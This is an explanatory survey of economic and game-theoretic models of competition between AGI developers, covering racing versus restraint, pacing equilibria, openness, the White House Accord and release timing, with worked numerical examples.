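Developers can give up safety by taking fewer precautions, but in practice much of the choice is about where to put researchers and compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

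If the same total resources are spread over more companies, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The economists also identify a critical market size above which companies still race, although reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. Below that size, a company that reaches AGI can expect to benefit.

In the two-developer example, a developer racing alone expects +10 from reaching the goal. When two race, the one that gets there first expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the critical size lies between one developer and two. The second developer still joins, because it expects −50 if it joins and −60 if it stays out. Dziuda describes this reasoning in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Since a catastrophe would also hurt companies outside the market, "they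 may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In the example, both developers would vote for an enforceable ban on racing, since it would raise their payoffs from −50 to 0. Without the ban, both would race. A self-interested developer could therefore ask for a common rule and still refuse to slow down until the rule exists. This might explain why some AI executives warn about the dangers of the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on it.

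In the model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on danger depends on the number of companies. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because the companies spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting compute could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry, even though it would delay AGI.

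The model divides speed from safety too sharply, because some safety work also wins customers, though preventing rare catastrophes seldom does. It also assumes that companies see enormous value in being first. If a lead mostly brings a few months of extra sales, the pressure to move resources away from safety is much weaker.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible danger would make everyone stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no such effect when all the competitors would suffer equally. Two players, which Tan mostly treats as the United States and China, are deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

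leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

- V is the value of working AGI.
- π (pi) is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.
- I is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

A player wants to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

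leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose the prize V is 100, π is 0.6, D is 200, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, whereas the follower expects −80. Each player would rather deploy AGI than let the other do it, although both expect to lose. With these numbers, a player wants to lead whenever the prize is above about 17, but leading has a positive expected value only above 150. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the upper limit rises to 1,350 but the lower limit stays at about 17, so the greater damage deters nobody.

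Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country can normally avoid war by not striking first, so the harm a war would do is only a reason not to strike. In the AGI race, a player that holds back still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

For the same reason, Tan expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not stop the race by itself. It might convince both players that D is larger than they thought, but D has no effect on who wants to lead. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent, then by its own estimate, leading reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With D at 200, this adds what Tan calls a "saviour premium" of 20 to the value of leading. If a warning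 shot doubled D, the premium would be 40. The players most worried about catastrophe would then be the most eager to lead. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

A warning shot might also lower both players' estimates of π, which would make the prize seem less likely and so raise the value at which they want to deploy. That effect is small when deployment costs little. In the example, halving π to 0.3 raises the lower limit only from 17 to 33. A warning shot could have a bigger effect by prompting governments to act. Tan accepts that a disaster could change the race if it were severe enough to bring in heavy liability or a rule for sharing the prize, since either would change the payoffs.

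The model's weakest point is its assumption about what happens when a player waits. The danger cancels out only because the rival deploys at the same time with an equally risky system. But Tan also assumes that π rises as players spend longer on safety research. If both players would use another year to make their systems safer, waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe, and D would no longer cancel. Tan allows for part of this by noting that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader could ignore the rival and wait until AGI was worth the risk.

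The assumption that the follower gets almost nothing also matters. Leads in AI have tended not to last, which would give the follower a substantial share. If that share were 30 percent, a prize of 42 would still be enough to start the race. If it were 45 percent, the prize would have to be above 167, so nobody would race for 100. Tan's result therefore holds if the follower gets a moderate share, but not if coming second is almost as good as coming first.

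### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

If racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rival does, slowing down alone is against its own interest. Several writers object that people have accepted this description too quickly. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when racing is not in their interest. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. The cities don't know whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing others do this is a poor reason to join them.

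Leopold Aschenbrenner, who defends racing, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for superintelligence would be very unstable, because a side that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, who also defends racing, argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival succeeded. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

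*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher that quotes both of them, replies with a simple calculation. If the rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below

1 / (1 + loss from doom ÷ gain from winning).

The limit is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, a developer will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, either both hold back or both race, and both sides prefer the first.

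Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for two countries at RAND, the research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In their model, someone will certainly develop AGI, so holding back means choosing a slower, safer method rather than giving up. The first country to get there receives A and the second receives B. If either hurries, both bear an expected cost c. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating a hurried one. Hurrying is the best choice whatever the rival does when

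(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If winning is worth 100 (A), second place is worth 20 (B), and a careful country has a 0.2 chance of beating a racing rival (x), the left side of the inequality is 24. A shared cost below 24 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a higher one produces a coordination game. The left side shrinks as x or B rises, so the case for racing is weaker if a careful country still has a good chance of winning or if second place is worth having.

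Tan replies that RAND's model describes countries choosing before a race begins, while the suicide region applies once the race is under way and each player expects the other to accelerate. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in RAND's model too, a country that expects its rival to hurry should hurry, however large c is. In that model, one hurried project already brings the full danger, so a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one.

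Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, finding conditions under which a country should pause even if its rival keeps racing. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a country that pauses slows down but may still win. If both countries think losing control would be harmful enough, neither has reason to race, an outcome the paper calls "Safe Harmony". If they think the harm would be somewhat smaller, the leading country may pause while the one behind keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a mutual pause currently looks limited, although they think the perceived harm of losing control is rising.

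The two-developer example can produce all of these outcomes. Call the loss from a catastrophe L. Racing alone is better than holding back when 70 − 0.3L is above 0, which means L is below about 233. Joining a racing rival is better than staying out when

30 − 0.4L > −0.3L, or L < 300.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Best reply if the rival holds back | Best reply if the rival races | Kind of situation |
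|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75 | Race | Race | Both race and expect to gain |
| 75 to 233 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 233 to 300 | Hold back | Race | Coordination game |
| Above 300 | Hold back | Hold back | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

If a catastrophe meant a loss of 350, for example, the developer's expected payoff would be −110 from joining the race and −105 from staying out. It would still face a 30 percent chance of catastrophe because of its rival, but it would be better off not adding to that risk.

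These categories need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would break an agreement if it could get away with it, so the agreement needs penalties. In the coordination game, each developer needs only good evidence that the other is holding back. Above 300, neither penalties nor such evidence is necessary, although a developer might still need convincing that the danger is real. In other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers can adjust their speed over time, and in some situations rivals pause without any government intervention.

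### What a developer would have to believe

The figure of 300 depends on how much danger the second developer adds. In the example, the second developer raises the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 40 percent. Only the size of that increase changes in the next table.

| Danger added by the second developer | Loss above which it should stay out of the race |
|---|---|
| None | No loss is large enough |
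| 1 percentage point | 3,450 |
| 5 percentage points | 650 |
| 10 percentage points | 300 |
| 20 percentage points | 125 |

The first row is Tan's case, in which the catastrophe cancels out. So a developer that thinks disaster is likely can still conclude that it should race, if it believes its rival has already created nearly all of the danger. With an added danger of 20 points and the original loss of 200, each developer should race if the other holds back and hold back if the other races, so one would probably go ahead alone.

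A second developer probably adds a fair amount of danger, because it might lose control of its own system and its presence could make the first developer cut its testing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A developer that treats its rival's speed as fixed will miss this effect. But the added danger might be small if a rival has only weeks to go and would not respond to anyone else's decision.

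Fear of losing also raises the threshold. Suppose the winner would use its AGI against the loser, so that losing safely means a loss of 100 instead of nothing. The loss above which a developer should stay out then rises from 300 to 700. The loss above which racing alone stops being attractive remains 233, because a developer can't lose to a rival that holds back. Strong fear of the rival therefore makes a race harder to leave, but doesn't by itself turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

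A developer's choice also depends on how large it thinks the prize is. A company worth 1 trillion dollars that races for 100 billion in profit is risking ten times what it could gain. This corresponds to a loss of 1,000 in the example, so the company should hold back even if its rival races. If it believes the winner will gain a position worth 1 trillion dollars, it is risking only as much as it could gain and should race. The choice depends just as much on its estimate of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe were 3 percent with one developer racing and 4 percent with two, the company should race even for the 100 billion, because it should hold back only if the loss were more than 48 times the prize.

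These sums count only what shareholders could lose. A chief executive who expects a catastrophe to kill everyone might put the loss far higher. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10 percent or more. If one developer racing alone creates a 10 percent chance of doom, anyone who thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. For these leaders, the case for racing depends heavily on believing that others will race anyway.

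A developer's belief that its rival will press ahead can be wrong. Polborn recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to continue if the calculated risk was below about three in a million. That limit suits someone who thinks extinction is roughly 330,000 times as bad as winning is good, though Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely. The Americans continued partly because Germany might get the bomb first. But Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that a similar fear of an uncontrollable chain reaction contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

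## When does shared danger lead rivals to hold back?

In the two-developer example, each developer chose once between racing and holding back. Real developers can change speed from month to month, and they can partly see what their rivals are doing. If one slows down, its rival may slow down too, and if it speeds up, it may start a race. This gives even developers that care only about profit a reason to hold back that they wouldn't have if they chose only once.

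### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that each choose a development speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, the fastest possible. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets a threshold for capability. There is no danger while the more capable system is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

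If both companies race, they advance at speed 1 and move further and further past the threshold. They can instead both advance at speed g, which keeps them level with the threshold, and run no risk. This is a form of pacing, which means raising capability more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

Four rates decide which is more profitable:

- α (alpha) is the rate at which a company's profit grows when it advances at full speed.
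- β (beta) is the rate at which that profit shrinks when the rival advances at full speed. It is smaller than α.
- r is the rate at which the company discounts future profit.
- λ is the hazard above the threshold, which stays constant in this simple version.

If both companies race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β. If both pace, it grows at g(α − β). A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate a is worth 1 / (r − a) to a company that discounts at rate r, and a hazard that could end the profit works like extra discounting. So

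value of pacing = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

value of racing = 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up. If the hazard rises as the companies move further past the threshold, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

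Suppose, for illustration, that α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent, r is 12 percent, and safety advances at half the top speed, so g is 0.5. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race and 5 percent if both pace, so pacing is better for both whenever the hazard is above 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent, pacing is worth 14.3 times a company's current annual profit and racing is worth 8.3 times.

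The 5 percent limit would be much higher in a faster-growing market. If racing doubled both companies' profits every year, they would do better to race unless the hazard exceeded about 35 percent a year.

### Why a better outcome for both is not enough

A company cannot get the 14.3 just by slowing down. If it is level with a rival that keeps racing, slowing down does not reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the leading system. A company that is ahead can remove the danger by staying at the threshold, but only until its rival catches up.

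While it waits, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is 15 percent a year in the example. Its rival's progress harms it just as much as before. If the rival will never slow down, the leader therefore gains from holding back only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. This threshold is higher than the one for joint pacing because joint pacing also reduces the harm from the rival's progress.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold, three months of full-speed progress ahead of its rival, and the hazard is 10 percent. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in six months. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's profits are worth 8.1 times their current level, less than the 8.3 times they would have been worth if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down on drawing level, the leader's profits are worth 13.6 times their current level. The danger and the market are the same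 in both cases, so the leader's decision depends entirely on how it expects the rival to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans that neither company could improve on by changing its own.

| Hazard in the example | General condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
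| 5 to 15% | Between the two limits | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 15% | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, and racing in all circumstances is not |

Between the limits, the companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. Above 15 percent, the threat would no longer be believable, but the companies would not need it.

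Even a high hazard does not guarantee restraint if the companies are already far past the threshold, because they would have to stop for a long time while safety caught up, and their existing systems would stay dangerous throughout. In the example, at a hazard of 10 percent, two equally advanced companies could agree to stop if they were no more than about 2.1 years of full-speed progress past the threshold, and the pause would last up to 4.3 years. If they were further past it, both would do better to keep racing, so restraint is easier to establish early.

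Faster safety research makes systems safer and also makes pacing more attractive. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the table would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. A hazard of 10 percent would then be enough to rule out permanent racing. But the companies in the model can't change how fast safety advances. The model also counts only their lost profits. If they cared about harm to other people, they would pace at lower levels of danger.

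### What rivals cannot see

A company's threat to race if its rival speeds up works only if the company notices that the rival has done so. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the company may notice late.

In another version of the model, each company sees the other's progress only when the other deploys its system, after a fixed lag, L. A company that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L. With a lag of six months and g at 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both companies are now moving at full speed.

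Pacing fails if the hazard is below the lower limit, no matter how short the lag is, and can survive if the hazard is above the upper limit, no matter how long the lag is. If the hazard is between the two limits, pacing can survive only up to a certain lag. The next table gives that lag for the example and for a market with fiercer competition.

| Hazard a year | Gain from own progress (α) | Loss from rival's progress (β) | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
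|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 30% | 20% | 8.5 months |
| 6% | 30% | 20% | 17 months |
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 7.7 years |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 17 months |

On these numbers, a few months of secrecy would not ruin an arrangement between companies that both saw a serious danger. The same secrecy could ruin it if the danger was barely enough to justify pacing, or if each company's progress came mostly at the other's expense.

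The secretly built lead is the closest thing in the model to a capability jump. Speed can't go above 1, so no company can leap ahead, although outsiders would see the hidden progress all at once. A real jump would be harder to deter. If a new method let one company advance at four times the normal top speed for six months, its lead over a pacing rival would equal 21 months of progress at normal top speed instead of three, and the rival's threat to race would come much too late.

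The model also leaves out some of the danger of a jump. Its hazard depends on how far a system is past the threshold, not on how quickly it got there. In the version with a lag, the danger starts only when a company deploys the system. A company that feared an accident in its own lab would have less reason to race in secret.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. One way would be to let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside each company and track what the company has built.

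### Whether openness always helps

Openness can also make a race worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the best combination of skill and corner-cutting always wins. In its version, two states compete and luck plays a part. If one state leads by d in performance, its odds of winning are e^(m × d) to 1, where m measures how strongly performance, rather than luck, determines the winner. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a state's performance. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73 percent chance of winning when m is 2, and more than 99 percent when m is 10.

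When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead can be careful and still expect to win. But if they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small gain in performance could decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when m, the measure of decisiveness, is about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.5 gives a 95 percent chance of winning.

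They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. By 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have slowed the American build-up. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed everyone that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are a few examples chosen to illustrate a model.

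The two models give different answers about openness partly because states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or respond to its cheating. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, which is why information is valuable to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different role where agreements are possible. Publishing capabilities might therefore speed up a close race between developers that have no understanding with each other, yet be necessary for developers that are trying to coordinate their pace.

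### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan estimates how much faster developers would move when competing than if they chose their speed together. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The difference comes from the contest for a commercial prize and from the hazard externality, which is the risk each developer imposes on others but doesn't factor into its own choice of speed.

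The contest is far from winner-take-all. A developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. Gan removes each force in turn and works out how the developers would behave without it.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
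| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction from removing both. If Gan removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

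The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger from its own speed weighs its gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as heavily against that danger. Either force alone produces a much slower race than both together.

The split also depends on how dangerous development is to begin with. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed.

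| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction compared with racing | 69 points | 21 points |
| Contest's share, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Contest's share, average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the externality accounts for more of the danger than the contest does. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough to explain such a fast race in the model, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. The researchers were not asked about a full-speed race, but a developer with similar views might race hard even if there were no prize for coming first.

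Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe under a common rule vary with the assumptions. For the 69-month path, the chance is 5.8 percent (rounded to 6 in some tables) if each developer spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. If each spends 25 percent, the chance is 4.1 percent. The 3.8 percent in the table above is for the case with less danger at full speed.

### How far to trust the numbers

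Most of these inputs are judgments or assumptions. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25 percent comes from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Gan assumes that developers put half their compute into capability research when they race and that the prize makes up half of what they stand to gain, then sets the strength of the contest to match those assumptions.

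The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout. Compute would grow about 2,900-fold in that time, so developers could finish using only 0.06 percent of it for capability research. In practice, a rule that strict would be close to a ban on such research for several years, and investors might not pay for so many chips under it.

A milder common rule, one that can delay the final milestone by at most 12 months, reduces the risk much less. The best such rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The 12-month limit is relevant because the AI Futures Project thinks a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's developers stopped, as Gan reports in a companion paper.

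### One developer's restraint, and full publication

If just one of the three developers slowed to the speed of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of compute they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the limit would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

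This result follows partly from Gan's assumption that each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, which means nobody can slow down on condition that others do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can make their pace conditional in this way, and at intermediate levels of danger this is enough to sustain pacing without a government. Gan's figures are a better guide to what happens when a developer slows down and its rivals do not reciprocate.

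Suppose every developer in Gan's model had to publish all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so moving faster would not improve anyone's chance at the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems at once, so that developer would face the whole danger created by its own work. With both incentives to rush gone, the developers would slow to the speed they would have chosen together.

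In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A developer that delayed publishing would keep a head start until it published, and research kept private would restore the incentive to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A developer that wanted to attempt a jump would have a strong reason to keep its best idea secret, so the scheme would need close enforcement.

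### Why the White House Accord leaves the race as it is

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
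- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

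The accord has no rules on how fast companies may develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

The accord could still make the race safer if it led companies to do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version in which every developer raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent of compute, because speed adds less risk when development is safer. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would undo between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement by racing faster.

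Gan does not model what the auditors might find out. An outside evaluator that told rivals how far each company had progressed would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model and could help companies coordinate their pace. As it stands, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it does not provide this information.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

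Shared danger can also affect when companies release a system they have already built. Choi and colleagues add a second company to their two-period model, in which a company can release at once or test first. A company that releases early keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later, provided the early system turns out to be safe.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a safe system earns 100 billion dollars for a company with the market to itself, but that it now earns this in each period. An unsafe system still costs the company 1 trillion. Each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and there is an 86 percent chance that both companies' systems are safe. Testing catches every unsafe system. A company that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 10 billion dollars in that period (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000). If both release, each serves half the market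 and, in the model, expects half the loss, or 5 billion. The later gain from releasing early is 86 percent of the extra market share.

| Share an early company keeps | Gain from releasing early if the rival waits | Gain from releasing early if the rival also does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | +2.9 billion | +7.9 billion | Both release early |
| 60% | −1.4 billion | +3.6 billion | Both release early, or both wait |
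| 55% | −5.7 billion | −0.7 billion | Both wait |

In every row, the companies would earn more in total by waiting. At 65 percent, each releases early anyway, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. At 60 percent, each would wait if it trusted the other to wait, but fear of missing out can push both to release early. Premature release is more likely when the two systems share the same risks, because both systems are then more likely to be safe at the same time. That makes the companies more likely to end up competing, so an early share of the market is worth more.

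Fear of missing out has this effect because two companies that release together split the loss. Splitting it may be reasonable for ordinary faults, where a company with half the customers does half the harm, but it does not suit loss of control over a system. If each company had to pay the full 1 trillion dollars for its own accident, a company that joined an early rival would expect to lose 55 billion dollars in the first period. Under that assumption, at a share of 65 percent, one company would release early and the other would wait.

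The opposite problem arises when testing is poor and the systems are so similar that one company's release shows whether the other's is safe. Each company would then like its rival to go first. Suppose there is a 13 percent chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch 75 percent of unsafe systems, and a company that releases early keeps 55 percent of the market. If one company releases early, the two expect to earn 44 billion dollars between them, but the one that took the risk expects only about 5 billion of that. If both wait and rely on tests, each expects 15 billion, for a total of 30 billion. Both therefore wait, even though their combined expected earnings would be higher if one released early.

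Choi and colleagues call this reluctance to go first "insufficient entry," but it is insufficient only for maximizing the companies' joint profit. If an unsafe system did $10 trillion of harm and a safe one brought customers $400 billion in each period, society would expect to lose about $430 billion from the early release and $134 billion if both companies waited and tested. The companies' reluctance therefore spares the public the larger expected loss.

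As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that chance is very high, no company releases early, whether or not it has a rival. In the case that Choi and colleagues examine in most detail, where a company would lose as much from an unsafe system as it would earn from a safe one, the threshold is about 73 percent.

A developer might apply the same reasoning to a capability jump and let a rival try first. It would learn whether the method worked and which safeguards failed, without paying for the experiment. But in this model, a rival's failure does not harm the waiting company. If the failure were a catastrophe in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, it would destroy the waiting company too, so waiting would let a company learn only from accidents that both companies survive.

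## Are developers that have fallen behind more likely to gamble?

A developer that waits for a rival to try a risky method can learn from the rival's mistakes, but this helps only if it can still win afterwards. A developer that is already losing may not be able to. If ordinary progress would leave it behind anyway, it may prefer an uncertain project, even one that achieves less on average.

### Why a losing firm may want uncertainty

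Suppose two firms have one round of development left before customers choose between them, and the follower is 5 units behind. Each firm can take a certain gain of 5, or try a project with a 30 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 70 percent chance of gaining nothing. If the leader takes the certain gain, the follower needs to gain more than 10 units to win. The uncertain project has a lower average gain (4.5), but it is the follower's only way to win.

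The leader has no such reason to gamble, because it wins if both firms take the certain gain. It might still want to gamble if it expects the follower to. The table shows the follower's chance of winning if it gambles.

| Leader's current lead | Leader takes the certain gain | Leader gambles on a different project | Leader gambles on the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 30% | 21% | 0% |
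| 12 units | 0% | 21% | 0% |

With a lead of 5, a leader that gambles on a different project from the follower's loses only if its own project fails and the follower's succeeds. With a lead of 12, the follower cannot catch up this round if the leader takes the certain gain, so gambling would give the follower its only chance. In the last column, both firms depend on the same idea, so they succeed or fail together and the leader stays ahead.

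Economists have found the same pattern in longer races. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models a race in which players choose how variable their progress is but not its average. In this model, patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. In a close race, leaders could therefore gamble as well as laggards.

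### Copying the leader or trying something else

A laggard can also add uncertainty by working on something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that each choose between two lines of research every period. Either both firms advance one step or neither does if they choose the same line, but their results are independent if they choose different lines.

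Suppose one line of research has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 40 percent. A laggard that copies a leader on the better line never closes the gap. If it takes the other line, it gains a step on the leader 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and falls a step further behind 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5). It loses ground on average, but it has some chance of catching up.

The leader would lose more if the laggard caught up than it would gain from a longer lead, so it wants to choose the same line of research as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one. In equilibrium both firms choose at random, but when one line is slightly better, the leader chooses it more often. Laggards' gambles therefore tend to widen the gap on average, although a few succeed. If one line is much better, both firms choose it.

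Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race in which the leader copies the other boat's moves. With more boats, the leader can't copy everyone, and Cabral suspects that research races with more than two firms are similarly complicated. Frontier AI has several developers, and they often don't know which methods their rivals are trying, so a leader would find it hard to protect its lead by copying them.

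### Why a laggard might give up instead

Older theories of research races suggest the opposite. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A later paper, *Racing Under Uncertainty*, calls this the "discouragement effect". In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

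Laboratory evidence gives this some support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people in simulated patent races and found that average effort was highest when the two players were level.

These findings are compatible with the theory that laggards take more risks, because they concern how much a firm spends, whereas Cabral's models concern what kind of project it chooses. A developer could cut its research budget and still spend what remains on a long shot.

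*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a contest between two competitors. At every moment, each can drop out for good, advance at a steady rate, or take a risky action that makes its progress unpredictable. Staying in costs money, and only the competitor currently ahead can win the prize. The competitor that is behind takes the risky action, however low that action's average return is, until it falls so far behind that it drops out.

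The leader's behaviour depends on the average return:

- If the risky action does no better on average than steady progress, the leader never takes it.
- If it does somewhat better, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to dropping out, in order to drive it out of the race.
- If it does much better, both competitors take it whatever their positions.

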